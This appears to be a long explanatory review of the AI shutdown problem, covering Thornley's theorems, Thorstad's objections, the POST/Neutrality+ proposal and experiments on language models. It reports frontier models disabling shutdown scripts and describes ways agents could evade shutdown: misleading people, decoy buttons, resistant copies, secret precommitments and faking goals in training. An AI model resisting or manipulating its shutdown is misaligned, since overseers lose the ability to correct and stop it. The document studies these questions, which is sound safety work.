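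A patient agent will accept less now in return for enough later. Suppose it is willing to give up one fact now for two more later. It then prefers ⟨5, 20, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩, which it in turn prefers to ⟨15, 0, shutdown⟩. Now compare the middle one, ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩, with ⟨10, shutdown⟩, in which the press comes a step earlier. By Completeness, there are only three possibilities:

- The agent prefers ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it also prefers ⟨5, 20, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It would give up 5 facts at step one to avoid being shut down at step two.
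- The agent prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It then also prefers this to ⟨15, 0, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 5 facts at step one to be shut down at step two.
- The agent is indifferent. Both conclusions then follow.

The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. If it would trade 8 facts now for 10 more later, then in the first case it prefers ⟨2, 20, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, giving up 8 facts instead of 5.

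In Thornley's example, a minimally useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts at step two to finding 50 at step one. If it is also indifferent between shutting down at step two and finding nothing at step two, then shutting down at step three, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would use all the resources that could have gone into finding 50 facts to keep itself running.

The theorem compares whole lives, and doesn't establish that an agent will get the chance to trade 5 facts for a longer life. The longer lives in these examples are also very productive. Thornley therefore concludes that patient agents will make sacrifices to manipulate the button in some cases, but not whenever they can. The legal paper *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the three theorems as a tradeoff in which the discrimination and patience that make an agent useful can also strengthen its incentive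 to manipulate the button.

### Which conditions a useful agent could break

Some of the conditions are poor candidates to give up because an agent that violated them wouldn't be useful. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead. If it violated Better Chances, it might prefer success to failure but not prefer a higher chance of success, which would make it bad at almost any task with an uncertain result.

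A useful agent could perhaps violate Transitivity or the condition on shifted lotteries. But the proof of the First Theorem uses these conditions only to extend preferences from one version of U and P to another, and Thornley doesn't see how violating them would keep the agent from interfering with the button. Transitivity matters more in the Second Theorem. Suppose an agent always picks a long life with 5 facts over a long life with 4, but sometimes picks a given short life over either of them. By Thornley's behavioral definition, it has a preferential gap between the short life and each long life, so it violates Completeness. If one instead described it as indifferent in both comparisons, it would violate Transitivity.

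Armstrong's utility indifference breaks Option Set Independence because its compensation makes the value of shutdown depend on what else is available. If the only job available is worth 1, shutdown is also worth 1 and the agent is indifferent between them. If a job worth 2 becomes available, shutdown is worth 2 as well, so the agent now prefers shutdown to the first job, although neither has changed. Thornley sees some promise in this approach but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

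Thornley also considers making the agent less discriminating or less patient. An agent that didn't care how many facts it found would escape the Second Theorem, but it would be a poor researcher. Trainers could make an agent impatient by giving it less reward for later results. It would then be willing to sacrifice less to manipulate the button, but it would also be less useful, and even a minimally patient agent will sacrifice something in some cases. Impatience would therefore be enough only if people could ensure that manipulation always required a bigger sacrifice than the agent would make. *The Law of Stop* compares this with the stricter requirement in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the utility gap that rules out evading shutdown must be infinitely larger than the utilities of ordinary tasks. If the gap is finite, a good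 enough opportunity can make manipulation worthwhile.

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. The remaining candidate to give up, and the most obvious one, is the agent's indifference to whether it has attempted manipulation.

### Training the agent not to touch the button

An agent that dislikes manipulating its button, like the coffee machine that engineers train not to tamper with its switch, violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. It also violates Pareto Indifference, because if two lives were equally long and productive but it had tampered with the button in only one, it would rank that one lower.

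In Thornley's example of such training, engineers put the agent in an environment where it can block a person's access to the button, and give it less reward when it does. After enough rounds, it reliably lets the person through. The engineers might conclude that it has learned to avoid manipulation in general, but it might only have learned not to block people's way. It could still talk people out of pressing the button with misleading arguments, hide behavior they wouldn't like, build a decoy button, get another agent to do the blocking, or make a copy of itself that doesn't respond to the button.

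The engineers could train against each of these methods too, but they still couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or a collection of specific ones. Thornley thinks the collection is a real possibility because no simple formula separates manipulation from other behavior. By the Third Theorem, a patient agent may be willing to sacrifice a good deal to find a method that the engineers didn't train against.

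The aversion could also be general but too weak. It might outweigh anything the agent could gain in training, but not what the agent could gain later, when it gets a chance to achieve far more. A patient agent will sometimes sacrifice a lot to manipulate its button, so it might also act against its aversion.

In a later post, Thornley traces these doubts to problems that affect attempts to train an agent to do whatever people want. Trainers may reward manipulation because they don't notice it. The agent may learn a different goal from the one they rewarded. Or it may understand that it is in training and pretend to have the right goal until it is deployed. Thornley still thinks the training is worth trying, but argues that it can't by itself assure anyone that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, at least until people understand the inner workings of AI systems much better. The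 three theorems don't depend on this argument.

### What a request changes

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. The example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating the thing, but prefers to drop it given the command. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general and prefer to shut down once someone asks.

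Thorstad models this by adding an earlier step to Thornley's setting, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. One effect of a request is to give the agent reason to think that the person has noticed a danger, especially if the request is emphatic. Suppose the agent assigns 10 to finishing its job, 0 to shutting down and −1,000 to causing a catastrophe. If it thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, carrying on is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99. If a warning raises that chance to 5 percent, carrying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the agent prefers to shut down. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what people want from what they do, relies on the same idea.

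This is consistent with the First Theorem. The agent now prefers P to U, so it will choose Cause. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules that out, but Thorstad's allows it.

A shutdown request also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about people's wishes will mind having tampered with the button after such a request, even if it doesn't mind having tampered when nobody had expressed a wish. This agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. Thornley's framework can represent the agent without changes because it defines preferences over whole trajectories, including the past.

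Both effects depend on the agent caring about something besides its job. If the agent in the example gave catastrophe a value of 0, carrying on would still be worth 9.5 after the warning, and it would choose Prevent. Thorstad accepts that agents with little concern for people would behave like this, but argues that anyone who expects such agents has to defend that expectation. Thornley argues that it is hard to create an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that it doesn't follow that agents will care so little about people that they cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, just as Thorstad's dog often disobeys but won't eat its owner. Engineers need to train a specific aversion to button manipulation only if the agent would otherwise be inclined to ignore such warnings.

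This is a good answer to Thornley's worry about generality. An aversion to manipulation has to cover decoy buttons and subtle persuasion, whereas heeding an urgent warning of disaster is much simpler to learn. The answer is less convincing on strength, because the agent's concern for people has to hold in situations where the agent may have far more to gain than it ever did in training. It also doesn't address pretense, since an agent that only acted as if it cared could respond to every request in training just as a sincere one would.

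Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires agents to comply with shutdown requests and not to prevent them. An agent that acts to prevent a request hasn't yet received the warning that would change its beliefs, and its history doesn't yet include a request. An agent that cared about catastrophe might want to hear any warning people had for it, but that concern has to come from its training, not from the request.

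### From the theorems to catastrophe

Thornley and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. Thornley asks what would make people confident that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, so it matters to him if nobody can rule out a failure. Thorstad asks whether the theorems support a claim used in arguments for existential risk. The claim is that it is hard to design a competent agent that shuts down on request, and doesn't prevent such requests, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

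The theorems don't establish that claim. They describe what agents with certain preferences will do, but not which preferences training produces. An attempt to prevent shutdown may also fail, since Prevent in the First Theorem only has to make it slightly less likely that the shutdown button is pressed. An argument for catastrophe needs further premises: that the agent still prefers to keep running after a warning, that it can keep people from stopping it, and that what it does next would be disastrous.

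A 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, which Thorstad also examines, is about which preferences training is likely to produce. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behavior in training. The agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on into other states it has never seen. If a reward function favors shutting down, we can make a new one by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent can return to again and again. The new function favors staying on if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Both functions fit the training equally well, so the agent is at least as likely to avoid shutdown as to accept it. The more such states there are, the less likely it is to accept shutdown.

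Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to walk away from an unattended albino snake than to steal it. Trained systems respond to features that situations share, so what they learn about theft usually carries over to new cases, and what they learn about shutdown requests may carry over too. Thorstad agrees that training agents on many shutdown requests and catastrophic risks would make them safer. But the worry that current training includes too few of these is separate from Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which would give the same result in any new situation, however much training the agent had.

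## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

Thornley's Second Theorem depends on completeness. If a useful agent has complete preferences, it will usually prefer either a short run or a long one. Thornley therefore proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete in one particular way, and calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

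- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" still refers to behavior. Suppose a POST agent makes paperclips. It always picks a ten-step run with 50 paperclips over a ten-step run with 40. Between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run, it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, however many paperclips each contains. Adding paperclips to either run doesn't change this, so the agent escapes the Second Theorem. The definition also gives trainers a fairly definite target, since lacking a preference just means choosing at random. (Incomplete preferences also appear in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, in its game between a person and a machine.)

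Thornley wants people to be able to shut down even an agent whose training went wrong and left it caring only about a goal nobody intended, such as making paperclips.

In practice, an agent usually chooses between actions that make a short run or a long run more likely, rather than choosing the length outright. Suppose the paperclip agent can either leave its shutdown button alone or resist shutdown, and that resisting uses up the wire for one paperclip.

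| Action | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 |
| Resist | 1 | 9 | 99% | 8.92 |

An ordinary expected-utility agent resists shutdown. According to Thornley, a POST agent leaves the button alone because it only compares runs of the same length, and leaving the button alone yields 2 rather than 1 in short runs and 10 rather than 9 in long runs. The only advantage of resisting is replacing short runs with long ones, and the agent has no preference between those.

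POST doesn't imply this by itself, because it covers only single trajectories and both actions here are lotteries. Thornley derives it from POST in several steps, adding conditions that competent agents should mostly meet.

### From trajectories to lotteries

Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. The probabilities can differ, so leaving the button alone and resisting are same-length lotteries. Thornley first shows that a POST agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

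Under a condition called Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y must prefer some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. POST rules out any such preference when every outcome of X differs in length from every outcome of Y, so the agent prefers neither lottery to the other.

Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are harder to compare. One rule that seems natural, preferring an option that is better in some cases and not worse in the others, leads to cyclic preferences. Under this rule, a POST agent prefers a short run that certainly earns $3 to a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a short run earning $2 and a one-third chance of a long run earning $5. The certain $3 is better in two cases out of three and, for a POST agent, not worse in the other. The table shows six options, A to F, and what each gives in three equally likely states of the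 world.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option beats the one below it in two states, and in the remaining state the two runs differ in length. F beats A in the same way. An agent that followed the natural rule would therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and so on back to A. Acyclicity rules out such cycles. Non-Arbitrariness is roughly the condition that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries must also have them in the clearest cases, where one option is better in nearly every state and worse in none. Longer tables produce cycles in these cases too, so an agent that satisfies both conditions can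 have no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries.

Non-Arbitrariness is the least obvious of these conditions, but the proposal doesn't depend on it entirely. Thornley expects that the method for training POST could also train agents directly to have preferences only between same-length lotteries.

Thornley argues that a competent POST agent would not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because it never treats any length as impossible and so only ever faces same-length lotteries. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never change its mind, whatever evidence it saw. It might also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if its run had that length and gain nothing otherwise. So even an agent that has sabotaged its shutdown button should still give a small probability to shutting down early.

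### Refusing to pay

The next condition is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give up anything to shift probability from some of them to others. In Thornley's example, an ice-cream shop gives away a cone, a spinning wheel decides the flavor, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer who has no preference among the flavors will keep the dollar, whether or not their preferences are complete.

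Thornley expects training to instil this without special effort. If a coffee-fetching agent bribes a barista to hand over the left cup instead of an identical right cup, it wastes its user's money, so trainers will correct it.

Together with the previous step, this condition implies *Neutrality*, which means roughly that the agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. More precisely, suppose X and Y are same-length lotteries. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y at every possible length, and more at some length, it always chooses X. In the paperclip example, leaving the button alone is better at both lengths, so the agent leaves it alone.

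To cover choices among more than two actions, Thornley adds Maximality, under which the agent never takes an action if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest. It follows that the agent never resists shutdown if some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good at every length and better at one. Thornley thinks this condition holds in almost every situation, because resisting uses up resources the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

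The argument works only if manipulating the button requires some sacrifice. In the First Theorem it requires none, so Prevent, Leave and Cause all give the same results at each length, and a POST agent would pick among them at random. But a tiny sacrifice is enough, because a neutral agent won't give up even one paperclip for a longer run, however productive. The patient agents in the Third Theorem, by contrast, would sacrifice more to keep running if they had more to gain.

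### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality keeps the agent from resisting shutdown, but it isn't enough to make the agent useful. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can choose between two options, Exploit and Invest. Exploit earns $1 now and nothing later, while Invest earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The chance of an early shutdown is 1 percent either way. Exploit is better if the agent is shut down early ($1 against $0) and Invest is better if it isn't ($3 against $1), so Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent should choose.

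The agent has to weigh gains in short runs against gains in long ones. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length meet the standard axioms of expected utility, which gives it a separate utility function for each length. These functions have no common scale, but trainers can set one by offering the agent a choice between a half chance of a short run with an extra dollar and a half chance of a long run with an extra dollar. They teach it to choose at random between these offers, and then to switch reliably to whichever one they improve. This makes the agent indifferent between the offers, so the extra dollar counts equally in both kinds of run.

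With this scale, the agent must choose Invest:

1. Invest gives $0 in a short run and $3 in a long run. By Neutrality, the agent prefers it to an even chance of a short run with $0 and a long run with $2.50.
2. Moving $1.20 from the long run to the short run changes these amounts to $1.20 and $1.30. The agent is indifferent to this, because a dollar counts equally in both.
3. By Neutrality, the agent prefers $1.20 and $1.30 to Exploit, which gives $1 at either length.
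4. By Transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit.

The general proof repeats the second step until one option is better at every length. This requires the First Theorem's condition on shifted lotteries, but only for lotteries with the same probability distribution over lengths.

The result is *Neutrality+*. Write u(X, l) for the expected utility of action X if the run has length l, and P(l | X) for the probability of that length if the agent takes action X. An ordinary expected-utility agent picks the action with the highest value of

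Σ P(l | X) · u(X, l).

A Neutrality+ agent picks the one with the highest value of

Σ u(X, l).

In the paperclip example, the second formula gives 12 for leaving the button alone and 10 for resisting.

Such an agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't influence when it shuts down. It can treat some run lengths as more likely than others. If trainers make an extra dollar in a short run count only as much as an extra 50 cents in a long run, the agent will act as if the short run were half as likely as the long one. The agent doesn't need any false beliefs, since it can know that it could prevent a shutdown. Thornley sees this as an advantage over schemes that teach an agent that shutdown is impossible, because the agent might later discover that this is untrue.

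### Money pumps

Philosophers often defend completeness with *money pumps*, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. The ice-cream customer, who has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint, might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint. Neither trade goes against the customer's preferences, but the customer ends up with plain mint, which they like less than mint with chips. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has developed arguments of this kind for completeness. If they apply to AI agents, a capable agent might change its preferences to avoid ending up worse off, and so lose the gaps that POST requires.

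Thornley replies that agents with gaps can avoid such losses, for example by using *resolute choice*, which means picking a plan at the start and sticking to it even if a later step goes against the agent's preferences at that point. A resolute customer never plans to end up with plain mint when mint with chips is available. Some philosophers doubt that resolute choice is rational, but an engineer only needs an agent that chooses this way.

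Wentworth and Lorell make a stronger claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), reversing Wentworth's earlier view. They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by binding itself to more complete ones. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni over mushroom over anchovy, while David ranks anchovy over pepperoni over mushroom. John therefore vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and can reach pepperoni only through anchovy, they are stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

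They could instead sign a contract under which John gives up one veto and David gives up the other, each with some probability. If they set these probabilities correctly, both gain, because they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If a single agent with incomplete preferences is like this pair, it has a reason to bind itself in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences can't make an agent safe to shut down unless somebody finds a way around this argument.

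They admit that it isn't fully rigorous. It also assumes, oddly, that John and David think ahead when they write the contract but not when they trade. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that an agent that plans ahead can avoid dominated strategies without completing its preferences. The agent rules out any currently acceptable plan that was worse, at an earlier point, than another plan that is still acceptable. The ice-cream customer who has swapped mint with chips for pistachio then refuses plain mint, because it was worse than mint with chips when both were available. The rule only chooses among acceptable plans, so it never makes the agent act against its preferences.

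Petersen proves this for agents that at each step pick the plan that looks best, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The result holds without that restriction for agents that reason backward from their own later choices. It follows almost immediately for resolute agents, because they never carry out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

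Another worry is that an agent following this rule might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls "trammelling". Once the customer has given up the chips, they reliably choose pistachio over plain mint, which looks like a preference. Petersen answers by distinguishing what an agent's preferences permit from what it happens to do. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick one at random and walk toward it. An observer can then predict where the mule will end up, even though its preferences permitted either choice at the start.

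When options turn up that the agent never considered, Petersen proves only that trammelling is limited. It doesn't occur unless such options appear, and even then the agent never completes its preferences over every set of options, however many choices it faces. These proofs refute the claim that incomplete preferences by themselves force an agent into dominated strategies. They don't cover cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events, and they don't address whether training would produce an agent that follows Petersen's rule.

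The dispute also matters less than it seems for Thornley's final agents, because a deployed agent faces only same-length lotteries and Neutrality+ gives it complete preferences over those. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, where they lead the agent to ignore how likely each length is. This creates a different vulnerability, which Thornley acknowledges.

### Binding itself in advance

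As in the pizza contract, an agent could arrange to prevent its shutdown when a long run would go well and to cause it when a long run would go badly. The overall chance of shutdown could stay the same, but the remaining long runs would be better on average. Soares and colleagues found this kind of news management in their indifferent agent, and Neutrality+ agents do it too.

In Thornley's example, an agent is about to see a coin toss. After a bad result, it will certainly have a long run and earn $2 in total. After a good result, it will probably shut down early with $2, but if it keeps running it will earn $5. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only after a good result. The agent builds the robot if it is free, because the robot raises the average earnings of a long run from $2.50 to $3.33 without changing the average for a short run.

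The same habit makes the agent violate Independence, an axiom of expected utility under which mixing two options with the same third option can't reverse a preference between them. Suppose Allow gives an 80 percent chance of a short run with $1 and a 20 percent chance of a long run with $6, while Resist gives a 20 percent chance of a short run with $1 and an 80 percent chance of a long run with $5. The agent prefers Allow. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets this choice or a long run with $1. Before the toss, long runs average $1.83 if the agent plans to choose Allow and $2.78 if it plans to choose Resist. The agent would therefore like to commit to Resist in advance, even though it will prefer Allow if it gets the choice. Violating Independence also exposes an agent to money pumps, which gives it a reason to rewrite its preferences.

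Thornley thinks this will cause little trouble in practice. An agent that can't bind itself in advance never resists after hearing the news, as long as resisting takes resources. Binding itself also takes resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent scores 1 + 2.33 = 3.33 for building it and 2 + 2.50 = 4.50 for not building it. And since the agent ignores the risk of early shutdown, it won't spend money to hide what it is doing. If it can build the robot openly, which would almost certainly get the agent shut down at once, or secretly for slightly more money, it builds the robot openly.

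If the agent can bind itself easily and the easiest way happens to be secret, Thornley expects it to commit mainly to shutting itself down at once unless it gets the best possible news. This would be fairly safe but would make the agent nearly useless. These replies are reasonable predictions about how hard binding will be, but they replace a guarantee with a judgment about the agent's circumstances.

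### Resistance that costs nothing

The agent can also block its own shutdown if that is the best way to do its job. Thornley imagines a paperclip agent that builds a factory in the most convenient place, which is on top of the shutdown button. No other site would yield more paperclips, so Neutrality doesn't keep the agent from building there. If the button were somewhere else, the agent would leave it alone. Thornley recommends several shutdown mechanisms, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

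That works for accidents of location, but some kinds of interference might be useful in general. For example, a backup copy on another server protects an agent's work from ordinary hardware failures and also makes the agent harder to shut down. If such a copy improved the agent's results at every length, a neutral agent would make it, a weakness it shares with Holtman's agent.

Another problem arises when an agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one. Resisting gives 0 in a short run, but an agent that resists and survives concludes that it must be powerful and expects to make 10 in all. Neutrality doesn't settle this case. If both lengths count equally, Neutrality+ requires the agent to resist, since 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3.

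Thornley replies that surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent carry on. He adds that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is better evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent should resist only feebly. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of running for a long time from 10 percent to 10.01 percent. Both effects should also fade as the agent learns how powerful it is and how people treat it.

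People can also make resistance less attractive, for instance by promising not to trade with agents that resist, or by training agents to dislike resisting. Even a weak and inconsistent aversion would help, because it only has to make resisting slightly less attractive. Defining and detecting manipulation is still difficult, but this approach depends much less on solving that problem.

### Copies and successors

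Soares and colleagues required that an agent's subagents and successors obey shutdown commands too. POST doesn't ensure this. In reply to a reader's question, Thornley conceded that a POST agent would create subagents if doing so looked good enough at each possible trajectory length. For example, a POST agent that values paperclips would have reason to build a robot that makes more of them in both short and long runs, even if the robot resists shutdown.

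Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would also be neutral. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, and would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what the first one wants. Overseers could watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

This is plausible for an agent that works alone on a computer. It's less convincing for one that can hire or direct other AI systems, since those systems already exist and may not be neutral. The agent has no particular reason to prefer neutral helpers, so its overseers would have to require them.

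### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their jobs. In the example, an agent collects coins in a small grid world like those in which researchers have trained POST agents. The game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by stepping on a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets more coins. An agent trained for neutrality does as well as it can at either length, but chooses between the two lengths at random. If the short game yields one coin and the long game two, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long game yields 100, the average is 50.5 instead of 100. The loss grows without limit as the long game yields more coins, and Thorstad calls it a high "safety tax".

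Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who refuses to pay taxes because paying wastes money whether or not the authorities are going to jail them. The person's mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, where a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. Refusing seems better whether or not the windshield gets smashed, but paying makes a smashed windshield less likely. Thornley answers that the driver would rather pay and have an intact windshield than save $10 and have a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference for running longer, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But its user may well prefer that it run longer, and Thorstad's objection is about what the user loses.

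The coin game exaggerates one part of this loss because its agent chooses a length outright, as agents do when they are being trained to become neutral. In deployment, a neutral agent would choose between same-length lotteries, so it wouldn't pick at random between a good plan and a bad one. It could also invest for the long term, as in the choice between Exploit and Invest.

Neutrality also doesn't make the agent careless about damage to itself. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so breaking down before the signal arrives doesn't count as being shut down earlier. Suppose a litter-collecting robot will receive the signal at step five. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of collecting 4 pieces of litter or being hit by a car and collecting none, for an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in traffic, it will collect 3, so it chooses to wait.

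But the agent does ignore the effect of its behavior on whether people keep it running, even when it could influence them by legitimate means. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that earns money for its user can work or steal. Working earns $1 now with a 1 percent risk of early shutdown, while stealing earns $2 now with a 99 percent risk. If the agent keeps running, it earns another $100 either way. Stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. The user's expected gain is then $3, compared with $100 if the agent had worked.

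Thornley calls this recklessness a real but limited downside, because the agent doesn't resist when people shut it down. They can retrain it to care about the law, so that it prefers honest work to the theft, and try again. Other approaches may require designers to get the agent's goals right the first time, because an agent with the wrong goals might not let them correct it, but with POST they would have to get only neutrality right the first time. This argument is strong when the agent's mistakes are reversible, but weaker when the agent could do serious harm before anyone shuts it down, since the risk of shutdown won't deter it.

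The agent also can't use good information about when it will shut down. Its weights on short and long runs come from training, so an agent that learns it will almost certainly shut down tonight will still plan as if tomorrow mattered as much as before. This fault is more extreme in the indifferent agents of Armstrong and Holtman, which plan as if nobody will ever shut them down, while Thornley's agents give at least some weight to early shutdown.

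Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the danger hasn't been established and that developers may be accepting the loss for protection they don't need. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to make either an agent that does what people want or one that is reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

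### Nearly neutral agents

POST removes the conflict in the Second Theorem. An agent can have detailed preferences about its work and none about how long it runs, and nobody has to define manipulation or human values to describe such an agent. A competent agent would meet most of the other conditions in the derivation anyway. The exceptions are the conditions on what the agent loses by resisting shutdown or by binding itself in advance, which depend on its surroundings as well as its preferences.

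The remaining task is to produce the agent, and training seldom instils a condition exactly. Suppose an agent gives 99 percent of the weight in its decisions to a neutral average over short and long runs, and 1 percent to the ordinary expected number of paperclips. In the original example, it scores leaving the button alone at 6 and resisting at about 5.04, so it leaves the button alone. Now let the long run yield 1,000 paperclips if the agent leaves the button alone and 999 if it resists. Leaving the button alone scores 501 and resisting scores about 504.9, so the agent resists. Its preferences are the same in both cases, so tests with small stakes could miss the flaw.

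## Tests on trained agents and language models

Only experiments can show whether training produces agents like those in the shutdown theorems. In most experiments so far, a language model works on a computer task until a shutdown notice interrupts it. A few others test whether agents can be trained to be neutral about how long they run, as Thornley proposes.

### Math problems and a shutdown script

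The nonprofit Palisade Research ran the most widely reported experiment, described in Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish's *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). As Thorstad describes it, thirteen leading models had to solve a list of math problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. The model could run the command anyway, or it could disable the script and carry on. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems.

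With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. As in the coffee machine example, shutdown would have ended their task early. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Telling it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2 percent.

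In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued that the cause was ambiguous instructions rather than a drive to survive. They rebuilt the experiment from Palisade's published transcripts and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did, counting a model as compliant only if its very next action was to run the command that would shut it down. A model that investigated first and then complied counted as a failure.

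| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and shutdown will wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the notice comes only after the task is done | 100% |

The clearer instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. If the resistance had come from a drive to survive for its own sake, the threat to wipe and replace the models should have brought some of it back.

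Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. It also often wrote that the situation might be a trick. In the version with an advance warning, its reasoning in 89 percent of the failures raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game may conclude that the real puzzle is to get the key some other way.

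Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The Google DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in its version of the experiment and found it less effective than the team's own. One difference is that the team's instructions told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and it allows that the models may have a mild preference for survival that this experiment is too noisy to detect.

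A later fundraising post, Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, doesn't mention the DeepMind experiments. It repeats that some models disabled shutdown scripts despite explicit instructions not to, and attributes this to training methods that make models "go hard" at tasks. It also acknowledges that behavioral experiments mostly produce existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in some way under some conditions but reveal less about when and why.

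The difference between the two explanations matters less for the shutdown theorems, which don't assume a drive to survive. They require only an agent that prefers the results of continuing to run over the results of stopping, and an unfinished list of math problems can supply that preference. A commenter on the DeepMind post made this point, arguing that the models had recognized that shutdown would interfere with their goal but gave explicit instructions priority. A co-author replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goals from the prompt, developers can state there that shutdown comes first, but a goal that the model carried from one conversation to the next would be harder to override. The commenter answered that almost any goal would give the model the same reason to avoid shutdown, and that developers can't write an instruction against every unwanted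 behavior that could result.

In these experiments, a sentence or two was enough to change what the models did, which supports the author's narrow point. The experiments can't settle the wider point, because the prompt supplied every goal.

### Interruptions during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani and colleagues, October 2026) uses more ordinary material than tests in which a model fetching easy math problems suddenly learns that it is about to be switched off, since a model in that situation could reasonably suspect a test. The researchers cut off a recording of an AI agent at work at a random point, inserted a shutdown request and let a model respond. The six requests included a plain order to stop, a notice about a production failure and a warning that the agent had used 95 percent of its text budget. The model could stop, postpone or refuse, and it could first check a digital signature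 to verify that the request came from its trusted operator.

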